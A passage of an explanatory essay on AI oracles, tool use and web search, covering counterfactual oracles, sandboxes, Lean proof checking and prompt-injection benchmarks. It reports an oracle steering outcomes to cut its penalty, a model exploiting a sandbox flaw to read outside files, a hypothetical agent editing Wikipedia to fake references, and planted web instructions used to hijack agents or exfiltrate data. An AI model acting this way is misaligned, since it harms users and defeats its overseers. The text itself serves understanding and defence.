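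Squared error is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome does best by stating the probability it believes. Here the forecast does affect the outcome. Both forecasts are honest, but the one that makes the outcome more certain has the lower expected penalty. If a reassuring forecast brought the chance of a run down to 1 per cent, its expected penalty would be 0.0099, and the oracle would give that forecast instead. The score takes no account of which outcome the customers would prefer, so the oracle can cause a run without any aim of harming the bank.

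An oracle that answers in sentences has even more ways to influence events, because it can choose its wording as well as its number. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and adds that someone who asks about future dangers usually wants the opposite of a self-fulfilling prediction. A good warning leads people to prevent the danger. If an oracle is penalized when the danger it predicted doesn't occur, it has an incentive not to give such warnings.

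This incentive appears when a developer publishes a system's forecasts, waits to see what happens, and trains the system on the results. Training on old text doesn't create it.

### Plans that nobody can check

Users with good intentions can also come to harm when they follow a plan they don't understand well enough to check. Anthropic's trials provide evidence of this, although the company ran them mainly to study weapons. In Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, chemists found that the model's answers presented sourced, estimated and invented quantities with the same confidence. The only way to tell them apart was to work them out again. In September, reviewers of Mythos 5.1 were still finding figures that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic observed that users who know how to challenge the model catch more of its errors, and that other users carry them forward.

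Both reports also describe a peaceful exercise in which biologists and experts in using language models worked together to protect rice from an engineered fungus. In June, two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. In September, the teams with a specialist came out slightly ahead because they could spot fine technical points, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that was missing from the model's answers. Seven of the nine September participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, and people who couldn't have written a plan themselves usually struggle to find the mistakes in it.

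Small errors add up in a long plan. If each of 20 steps has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole plan has about a 67 per cent chance of being right (0.98²⁰). A reviewer who catches four out of five errors raises this to about 92 per cent. A reviewer who can't follow the steps leaves it at 67 per cent but may feel much more confident in the plan. Such mistakes protected the public in the weapons trials, but they would hurt patients in a plan for a hospital's oxygen supply.

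Zhang and colleagues warn that even human experts are losing the ability to judge models' work reliably. Mathematics is a partial exception because a program can check a formal proof line by line, but no program can check a plan to reorganise a hospital that way. A reviewer who misses honest mistakes would also miss a step that a system had included to serve its own goals.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

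Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their counterfactual oracle to remove the incentive to manipulate. On most occasions the machine writes its answer and shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. On a small, random share of occasions, which they call erasures, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the event, compares it with the hidden answer and pays the reward. The formula is

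R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the quantity to be predicted, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 10 per cent when no forecast is published. If the answer is erased before anyone reads it, a forecast of 10 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.09. A forecast of 98 per cent has an expected penalty of about 0.86, because it can't frighten customers who never see it. The oracle therefore writes 10 per cent every time, even when people will read the answer. It also gains nothing by persuading its operators to release it, because it is never rewarded for an answer that reaches them.

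A small experiment tested this with 26 invented companies. A simple neural network learned to forecast each company's profit. If the public saw the forecast, the profit became 70 per cent of its original value plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6 without publicity, the network learned to forecast 6, but once people read that, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when the forecast was erased before anyone read it, but not when it was made public. To be accurate in public, the forecast would have had to be 10.5, the only figure that would have matched the resulting profit.

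This design has several costs.

- The oracle learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, ninety-nine provide no training.
- An automatic judge must be able to score the answer, and the answer must have no way to influence the judge. Questions therefore have to be precise, with outcomes that a machine can observe.
- People must create the outcome even when they get no answer. A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors also test the treatment after an erasure.
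- The operators can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

The forecast also leaves out its own effects, which is useful for a warning but less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen after publication. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only inside the world model that the system uses to choose its answer, so no real answers are erased. Designers would have to specify that world model, which is difficult with a language model whose parameters come from training.

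Chat products work in nearly the opposite way, because their reward depends on the approval of raters who read the answers. A forecasting model trained only on questions about past events comes closer, since its answers in training could not have affected those events.

### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle, also from Armstrong and O'Rourke, can only pick from a list of answers that its operators have judged safe, so it can't send a dangerous message. In the extreme case, the only answers are yes and no. To ask which of a group of shares will do best next week, the operators list the companies and reward the oracle by the rank of its choice, from 1 for the best performer down to 0 for the worst.

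Limiting the oracle to a short list of possible answers does little to prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If it names a company, investors who read the answer may push up the company's share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle answers. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. In the bank example, the single word "run" could be enough to cause one.

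The oracle's goal must also cover only its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that each look harmless, or several oracles could split one between them. If the operators trust messages of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, they might ask two oracles for five bits each and choose among 1,024 combinations that nobody has judged. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow operators to combine answers this way only if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

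A chat reply far exceeds any such limit. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token can carry nearly 17 bits, so a 400-token reply could in principle carry over 6,000 bits. Companies could limit their products to multiple choice, but the products could then no longer provide the explanations, letters and code that most people want from them.

### The advice from 2012

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave an oracle's operators less formal advice, which was to reset the machine between questions, prefer narrow questions with answers they can check, and use the answers in ways they can reverse.

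Resetting a system hinders any long-term plans it might have, but users must then explain everything again after each reset, which rules out long projects. Chat products reset only between conversations, and many now save notes about the user for later ones.

A narrow question gives an oracle less room to steer the person asking. "Can the bank pay out a tenth of its deposits by Friday?" leaves it fewer choices than "What should we do about the bank?", although the second is often the question people most need answered. Checking an oracle's answers works well when checking is much easier than solving. If an oracle finds two factors of an enormous number, anyone can check them by multiplying. When checking takes as much expertise as the original work, an operator who insists on it loses most of the benefit of asking. Chat companies let their users decide what to ask and how much to check.

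Using answers in ways that can be undone limits the damage from mistakes that the checks miss. A railway can try a new timetable on one line for a week before it changes the others. This takes time, and some uses can't be undone, such as publishing a forecast of a bank run or an account of how to make a virus.

All of these proposals assume that the person asking means well, and a company that serves the public can't count on that. Classifiers such as Anthropic's therefore determine which questions get a full answer and from which model, a step the older designs didn't need.

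### The person in between

With a text-only system, every effect on the world passes through a person, who may stop it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 144 of the 153 participants failed to finish the core tasks, with or without AI, because they still had to grow the cells and handle the equipment themselves. Relying on a person also limits how fast the effects can happen. Other people may get involved too, such as a supplier who questions an order or a colleague who reads the plan.

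A reader can refuse to act on an answer, but how much protection this gives depends on the reader. Someone who asked for a weapon has no wish to refuse, someone the chatbot has persuaded may see no reason to, and someone who can't check a plan doesn't know when to. One person's refusal also can't prevent harm that comes from many people acting at once, as in a bank run. The protection is strongest for ordinary mistakes the reader can notice. A woman who gets the wrong train time from a chatbot can still look at the departure board before she buys her ticket.

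## What changes when the model gets a calculator or can run code?

A calculator is about the simplest tool a developer can give a language model. It makes up for the model's well-known weakness at arithmetic, and a person still decides whether to act on the answers. A tool that runs code can also do arithmetic, but depending on how engineers set it up, it may be able to delete files or send data over the internet too.

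### Long multiplication, one token at a time

Suppose a user asks a model for 4,738 × 6,295. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the training text probably doesn't contain this product and the model has to work it out. The answer is 29,825,710. The first two digits and the last digit are fairly easy to find. The last digit is 0 because 8 × 5 = 40, and rounding to 4,700 × 6,300 gives 29.6 million, so the answer probably starts with 29.

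The middle is harder. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0, then digit k of the answer is

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

where sₖ is the sum of all the products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column before, and "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. For the thousands digit, k is 3 and the sum is 8×6 + 3×2 + 7×9 + 4×5 = 137. The carry from the hundreds is 8, which makes 145, so the digit is 5 and 14 carries over. But that 8 came from six other products further to the right. This one digit therefore depends on ten of the sixteen products in the whole calculation, and a model that writes the answer straight off has to combine them all while it produces a single token. If it fails, it may write something like 29,836,710, which looks just as much like a product as the right answer does.

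Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small networks of the kind used in language models on four-digit multiplication. They wrote the numbers backwards so that the network could start with the units, as a schoolchild does. With ordinary training, the network still got less than 1 per cent of the answers right, and a larger one did no better. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between. The researchers then trained a network on examples that included the working, which they gradually removed. That network got every answer right. So a small network can learn to multiply without writing out the working, but it doesn't learn this from ordinary next-token training.

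*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is hard for the network because of how the problem is laid out, and not, as is usually thought, because distant digits affect each other. Each step of the school method needs only two digits and a carry. Writing the steps down helps under either explanation, because a model that first writes 4,738 × 5 = 23,690, then 4,738 × 90 = 426,420, and so on, does only a little of the calculation at a time.

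Writing out the steps still becomes unreliable when the numbers are long enough. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by long multiplication takes 10,000 single-digit products. A model that got each product right 99.99 per cent of the time, with independent errors and no checking, would get them all right 37 per cent of the time.

### Handing the sum to a program

With a calculation tool, the model writes a tool call containing "4738 * 6295". The scaffold runs it and adds 29825710 to the text, and the model copies the result into its reply. The model now only has to copy eight digits correctly into the call and eight from the result. The multiplication is exact, and a computer does it almost instantly even for 100-digit numbers.

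The model can still set up the wrong calculation. If a firm has 4,738 parcels that weigh 6,295 grams each, the load is just under 30 tonnes. If the model mistakes the grams for kilograms, the calculator will multiply correctly, but the model's answer will be nearly 30,000 tonnes.

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model turn each word problem into a short Python program, then ran the program to get the answer. On GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, this was 15 percentage points more accurate than PaLM-540B, a much larger model that reasoned in words. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) let a model teach itself when to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. Given a handful of examples for each tool, the model inserted trial calls into ordinary text. The researchers kept the calls whose results made the next words easier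 to predict, and trained the model on those. For example, a call that multiplies 4,738 by 6,295 passes this test if the text goes on to give the product.

Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If a model solves more of them when it runs code, training makes it run code more often.

Tools help the best current models less than one might expect on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. According to figures collected by R&D World (2026), tools raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 41.4 to 52.2 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 from 49.8 to 57.9, and Claude Mythos 5 from 59.0 to 64.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports a rise from 60.9 to 65.0 per cent. The gain shrinks as the models improve, and code accounts for only part of it. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of how Anthropic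 ran the test on an earlier model, lists web search among the tools.

Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33 per cent without tools and 93.88 per cent with them on ArXivMath, which takes its questions from the abstracts of new mathematics papers. The difference is about one problem in 49. Anthropic warns that some of the abstracts may have been in the training data.

Models still make many simple mistakes that a calculator can't fix. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently on groups of four related prompts. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers.

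### Where a tool stops being a calculator

A model can use a calculator and still fit the description of an oracle. The calculator's result depends only on its input, so it can't bring in news or instructions from outside. It also has no side effects, meaning that it does nothing except return a result, so the model can't use it to alter anything. Programmers call a function with these two properties "pure". The calculator could sit inside the box that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom imagined in 2012, and the people outside would still see only questions going in and answers coming out.

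A tool that runs code may or may not have these features, depending on where the code runs.

| What the model can use | Does the result depend only on the input? | Can it change anything outside? |
|---|---|---|
| A calculator | Yes | No |
| Code in a sealed sandbox, wiped after each run | Yes, if the clock and random numbers are fixed | No, unless the sandbox has a flaw |
| Code that can reach the user's files | No, it also depends on the files | Yes, it can alter or delete them |
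| Code with files and a network connection | No, it also depends on what is online | Yes, wherever the connection allows |

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. Code in a sealed sandbox can do far more than a calculator, such as simulate a bridge under load or try a million train connections. It can also run forever, so operators have to limit its time and memory.

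Wiping the sandbox between runs also matters. If files survive, the result of a call depends on what earlier calls left behind. Within one conversation, this is no worse than keeping notes. But if files last from one conversation to another, the system has a memory that survives the resets recommended in 2012, and the person asking the next question may not know what is in it.

The property clearly fails in the third row of the table, where a single line of code can erase a folder. It can also fail by accident in the second row. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated the incident low in severity, but the result of that run no longer depended only on the input. Developers have also found that test environments they believed were closed were connected to the internet.

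Ordinary chat products already go beyond the second row. The programmer Simon Willison notes that every chat on Claude's website has had an environment for running code since September 2025. The model can use it to install extra software and copy projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Installing software means downloading and running files that strangers wrote, which users may not realize if they think of the environment as a better calculator.

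### Better answers for every user

Even a perfectly sealed calculator changes the risk indirectly, because it makes the model's answers more useful. The numbers are more likely to be right. If the model also provides its program, a careful user can read it, change an assumption and run it again, which isn't possible with a figure the model wrote without running code.

A malicious user gets the same improvements. The model's mistakes in the weapons trials protected the public, so a tool that removes some of those mistakes also removes some of the protection. Other mistakes would remain, since Anthropic's chemists found invented quantities in the model's answers, and a calculation that uses an invented quantity is still unreliable. But a model that can run code can also test a program before handing it over, which helps as much with exploiting a security flaw as with repairing one.

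In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. The company filters risky requests and limits who can use the model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, which is open to everyone, and Mythos, which organisations must apply to use, are the same underlying model. Sealing the sandbox more tightly would not reduce this risk, because the danger is in the model's answers.

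### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a tool of this kind can remove any need to trust the model. Lean is a language in which a person or an AI can write a theorem and its full proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules. Like a calculator, the kernel only takes an input and returns a result.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It compares two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, too, the permanent has the same terms as the determinant but with plus signs throughout. For an n × n table, a computer can find the determinant in a number of additions and multiplications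 that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The new proofs show that this is impossible for the permanent. Anthropic's version shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

e^(c(ln n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. A fixed power nᵏ is the same as e^(k ln n), and (ln n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of ln n, so no fixed power is enough.

Both proofs come with Lean versions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that these certify the result well beyond what a journal would normally demand. A mathematician can use the theorem without asking whether the model was honest, or whether its training rewarded it for pleasing people, because persuasive writing doesn't affect whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof.

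No one has to understand the proof, or even read it. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the AI-written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous claim connected with the distribution of prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that this proof had a Lean certificate before any human appeared to have understood it.

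The reader still has to check that Lean has proved the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts those lines as a statement, though it would reject any proof of them. Of the 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, Xena estimates that about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. The essential definitions for the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines.

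Somebody also has to run the check. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger first put them in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. The blogger's computer then ran out of memory, and the check had to wait for a machine with 96 processor cores.

The kernel can have bugs of its own. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, got past Lean's official kernel and, because of a second, unrelated bug, a week-old version of the main independent checker. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that his team issued a fix one hour after the report. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean came with four additional kernels by October. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent,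 and the official kernel checked that proof. Mathematicians used this kernel on the Riemann proof.

Some people had begun to worry that an AI might look for a bug in the kernel instead of a proof, much as the imagined oracle looks for words that will make its guard release it. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on the new kernel, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to.

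A Lean check doesn't show that the article published alongside the code is correct either. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with its Lean version and found that the two arguments don't correspond. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. A person has to judge whether the formal statement has the same meaning as the original question.

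Outside mathematics, people can rarely write the whole question in a formal language. Software is a partial exception because a program is a formal object, so one can prove that it meets a written specification, though not that the specification covers everything its users need. Whether a drug works or a bank will fail depends on facts that no set of axioms contains. A proof can show that the bank will be able to pay its depositors on Friday if certain assumptions hold, but people will still argue about the assumptions. Similarly, the woman with a meeting in Edinburgh could get a proof that the eight o'clock is the latest train that arrives by two, given a particular timetable, but Lean can't check whether the timetable is out of date.

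## What changes when the model can search the web?

A model needs outside information to find out whether a timetable is out of date, and developers usually provide it through web search. Search is a reading tool, meant to fetch text without altering anything. But it lacks both properties that let a calculator fit inside an oracle's box, because its results depend on what strangers have put online and each search sends a request to someone else's computers.

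### One question, two channels

Suppose the woman with the two o'clock meeting in Edinburgh tells a chatbot that the meeting is a job interview with a rival of her employer, and that her employer doesn't know about it. She has heard there may be a rail strike, so she asks whether the eight o'clock train will still run on Tuesday. The model calls a search tool, has the scaffold fetch one of the pages in the results, and writes a reply based on that page.

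Before she has read a word of the reply, several things have left the system:

- the wording of the query, which goes to the company that runs the search engine
- the address of the page, which goes to whoever runs that website
- the time of each request and the network address of the computer that sent it
- any details from the conversation that the model put into the query or the page address

Other things have come in:

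- the titles and extracts of the search results, in an order that the search engine chose
- the text of the page, which may be wrong or out of date
- whatever else is on the page, such as adverts, readers' comments and text too small or faint for a person to notice

A text-only chatbot affects the world only through the people who read its answers. When the model can search, the woman still decides whether to catch the train, but in most products nobody reviews the query before the scaffold sends it. Strictly speaking, the system is therefore no longer an oracle, though one query about trains has hardly any effect.

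### What goes out

A sensible query would be "London Edinburgh train strike Tuesday". Adding the rival company's name and the word "interview" would not get the model better information about trains, and it would reveal to the search company something the woman wanted to keep secret. The request often comes from the chatbot company's computers rather than hers, which hides her identity unless the query reveals it. But several queries that are harmless on their own can together reveal a secret. Someone who saw one query about the train, one about the rival's office and one about notice periods in her employer's contracts could guess that she was interviewing with the rival.

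Websites also commonly log the requests they receive, and the chatbot company can't delete another company's logs. Resetting the model, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised in 2012, clears its text but not these logs. If a website published its visitors' searches, a later run of the model could find what an earlier run had searched for, so the web could carry information from one run to the next despite the resets.

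Fetching a web page can leave more traces than a user would expect. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the company DataDome that when the chatbot Grok fetched a single page, the website received 16 requests from 12 network addresses. None of the requests identified the visitor as Grok or its maker, xAI.

As early as 2021, OpenAI considered how a model that searches the web might also change it. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching and reading the web, with live access both during training and afterwards. The researchers pointed out that if the model could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Even if the people who demonstrated the task never did this, a model that happened to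 try it once would probably learn through reinforcement learning to do it again, because a better reference would earn a higher score.

They judged the risk from such side effects to be "very low", for two reasons. The model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, so it had no direct way to edit a page. A sufficiently capable system might find a way around this restriction, but WebGPT was far from capable enough. They argued that developers should have to provide stronger evidence of safety as models improve, even for web access during training, and suggested "tripwire" tests to catch bad behaviour early.

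This reasoning was sound for WebGPT, but it mainly concerned what the model could change, not what it could disclose. A model discloses some information even by following existing links. If a page has 32 links, the site's owner can learn up to five bits from which one the model follows, the same as from a message on Armstrong and O'Rourke's short list of 32 answers. Opening a link can also do more than fetch a page. For example, opening the link in a confirmation email may complete a sign-up.

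Neither of the two reasons applies to many current products. Anthropic notes that agents that control a browser can fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and the models are far more capable than GPT-3. A user who switches on "web access" may get a tool that only reads or one that can also act.

### What comes in

Models are given search so that they can take in information from the web, and this makes their answers about recent events much more accurate. Suzgun and colleagues tested six commercial chatbots for 14 days in February 2026. Each day they made 150 five-option multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 per cent correctly, Grok 4 95.0, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4, GPT-5 85.0 and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0.

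In one comparison, models answering questions about the day's news scored 51 to 61 per cent without search and 89 to 97 per cent with it. Blind guessing would score 20 per cent, so models can infer a good deal about the news from what they already know, but they need search for most of the rest.

These scores somewhat overstate the chatbots' accuracy. On one additional day, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the five options, and accuracy was 86.9 per cent with them and about 71 per cent without. The BBC is also unusually easy to find online, and Gemini 3 Flash, which scored highest, had written the questions. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

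The mistakes came mainly from the search rather than the reading. Of 1,497 errors, 38.8 per cent occurred because the chatbot found nothing useful, and 32.7 per cent because it found a different source on the same subject with different details. Only 3.3 per cent occurred because it misread the right source. For example, a BBC report in Hindi gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7 per cent. English sources gave 10 to 12 per cent, and chatbots that found those sources repeated their figure. All six chatbots did worst on the Hindi questions, with an average score of 79.3 per cent, and their answers to those questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site.

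Search also did little to protect users who had a fact wrong. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered a fact in the question, models that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 per cent. The worst model accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. If the woman asks why the union called off Tuesday's strike when it didn't, she may get a fluent explanation anyway. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues had also found that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question.

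A list of sources lets a careful reader check an answer, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8 per cent of its replies but came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often and came third. WebGPT's developers worried that citations would make people trust its answers too much. They also saw that their training encouraged the model to pick references that raters would find convincing, even if those references didn't fairly represent the evidence. Approval training causes the same problem without web search, but here the model can also use web pages to persuade raters.

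Search can make a false answer more likely as well as a true one. When WebGPT's developers asked whether dreaming of doing something and making a wish brings success, one version of GPT-3 declined to comment. WebGPT found an unreliable page and answered that one can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". It was still more truthful than GPT-3 overall. With search, the probability of an answer changes from p(answer | question) to

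p(answer | question, retrieved text)

so whoever wrote the retrieved text, or decided which text to retrieve, has some influence on the answer.

In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) changed only the second factor. They removed half or three quarters of the words from abstracts of scientific papers and had models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o fill them in with help from Google. The search tool returned only results from before a cut-off date, which was three years before the paper's publication, the date of publication, or three years after it. The quality of the completed abstracts varied with the cut-off, though less so for the more capable models. A search company could shift answers in the same way by changing its ranking, without writing anything false.

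Sometimes the text a model retrieves contains the answer to a test question. The BrowseComp benchmark measures how well models find information on the web. In a correction to its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes 11 "unintended solutions" in a version of the test where several agents work together. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again, the system still solved eight of them. Anthropic also found 11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still solved five in the same check.

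The corrections lowered the overall scores only slightly, from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent for Opus and from 82.62 to 82.07 per cent for Sonnet. A model may find a leaked solution without trying to cheat, because a search for an unusual phrase in a question can lead to a page about the test. Leaked solutions still make the score harder to interpret, because the difficulty of a test with web search, unlike that of a closed-book test, depends on what people have posted online since it was written.

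### Instructions hidden in a page

A page can also contain a prompt injection, which is text planted so that a model reading it follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. Suppose a page about the rail strike includes a line in tiny pale letters telling AI assistants to recommend a particular coach company. The woman would never notice the line, but the scaffold passes it to the model with everything else. If the model follows the instruction, it will give her an advert that looks like advice.

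Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In that attack, somebody types a command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command to the database separately from the typed text, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

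A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the woman's question and the web page all end up in one sequence of tokens. The scaffold can label the page as a search result, and developers can train the model to treat text with that label as information only. But the label is also made of tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions on the page. An attacker can keep rephrasing the planted text until some version works.

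Developers can't solve the problem by training a model to ignore every instruction it finds, either. If the woman's train is cancelled and she asks the model to help her claim a refund, it should use the instructions on the railway's website. The model has to judge whether she would want it to follow an instruction, and an attacker can write one that looks like something she would want followed.

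The attacker doesn't need to know who she is. Anthropic says any web page, embedded document, advert or script could carry such text, so anyone who can post a comment or buy an advert may be able to get it to the model.

### How often injections succeed

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public competition to test how well such attacks work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and control of a computer screen. In 32 of them, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. For example, an assistant checking for urgent email might mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In seven of the other nine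 scenarios, only the action counted, and in the remaining two, only the reply did.

Contestants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3 per cent of the total. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant. Contestants could see the conversation before they wrote their text and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could adapt over several turns might do better.

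Another benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), reports a higher average success rate for attacks. Across a range of models without defences, including old and small ones such as GPT-4o mini, 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded according to an AI judge and 15.4 per cent according to fixed checks. The attacks also interfered with users' tasks. GPT-4o mini completed 77.5 per cent of its tasks when not attacked and 62.6 per cent under attack, according to the AI judge.

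The rate can vary just as much for a single model. In September 2026 Anthropic published these results for Claude Fable 5.1:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without injection safeguards | Successful attempts with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Controlling a computer screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |
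| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The attacks in the benchmark come from Gray Swan's competitions. In the coding tests, the attacker is an AI system that Gray Swan trained on the same scenarios used in the test, an advantage few real attackers have. The browsing test is the closest to web search, and it uses attacks that had worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The safeguards in that test check both incoming text and outgoing actions.

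Most of Fable 5.1's failures were caused by a safeguard against malicious users, which made the product more vulnerable to malicious web pages. When its filters detect a request that might involve hacking, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is easier to trick. In the stronger coding test, all the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 had answered, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browsing test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came after a switch to an older model.

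Attacks may still be possible when such a table shows a zero. The browsing test had 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. If those 1,100 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.27 per cent (a common rule of thumb is three divided by the number of attempts). Attempts on the same scenario aren't independent, so the true rate could be higher. Attackers will also invent methods that the test doesn't include.

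The results for Claude Opus 5 show how quickly a figure can go out of date. According to The Decoder, when Anthropic released the model, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Gray Swan's benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the success rate for 15 attempts was 4.8 per cent. On the new browser test, 2.09 per cent of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them.

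Even so, resistance to prompt injection has improved a great deal. On the September benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2 per cent against the best model from another company and between 24 and 53 per cent against most others. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. But ITPro reports that OpenAI has also called injection a long-term security problem for its ChatGPT Atlas browser, and that Gartner analysts advised companies to ban AI browsers.

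The more people an attacker can reach, the lower the attack's success rate has to be kept. If a planted text works once in a thousand tries and 100,000 assistants read it, about 100 users will be harmed. An attacker who finds a text that works can also use it again, whereas ordinary mistakes happen more or less at random. For this reason Willison dismisses products that claim to stop 95 per cent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

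### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An injection that recommends a coach company does limited harm. Willison's main argument is that an attacker can steal data when a system combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The attacker can plant an instruction in that text to look up the data and send it to them.

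Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. A model that can't see private data can't leak it. If the model reads only trusted text, the attacker can't give it instructions. If it can't send anything out, an injection may still distort its answer but can't get the data to the attacker.

Web browsing supplies two of the three by itself. The pages are untrusted text, and every page request sends information to the website's owner, because the model can choose words to include in the address. A search query is less dangerous in this respect, since it goes to the search company and not to the attacker. But once a model can open any address, the user only has to connect a calendar or an email account to complete the combination. Even a link in the model's reply can send data out if the user clicks on it.

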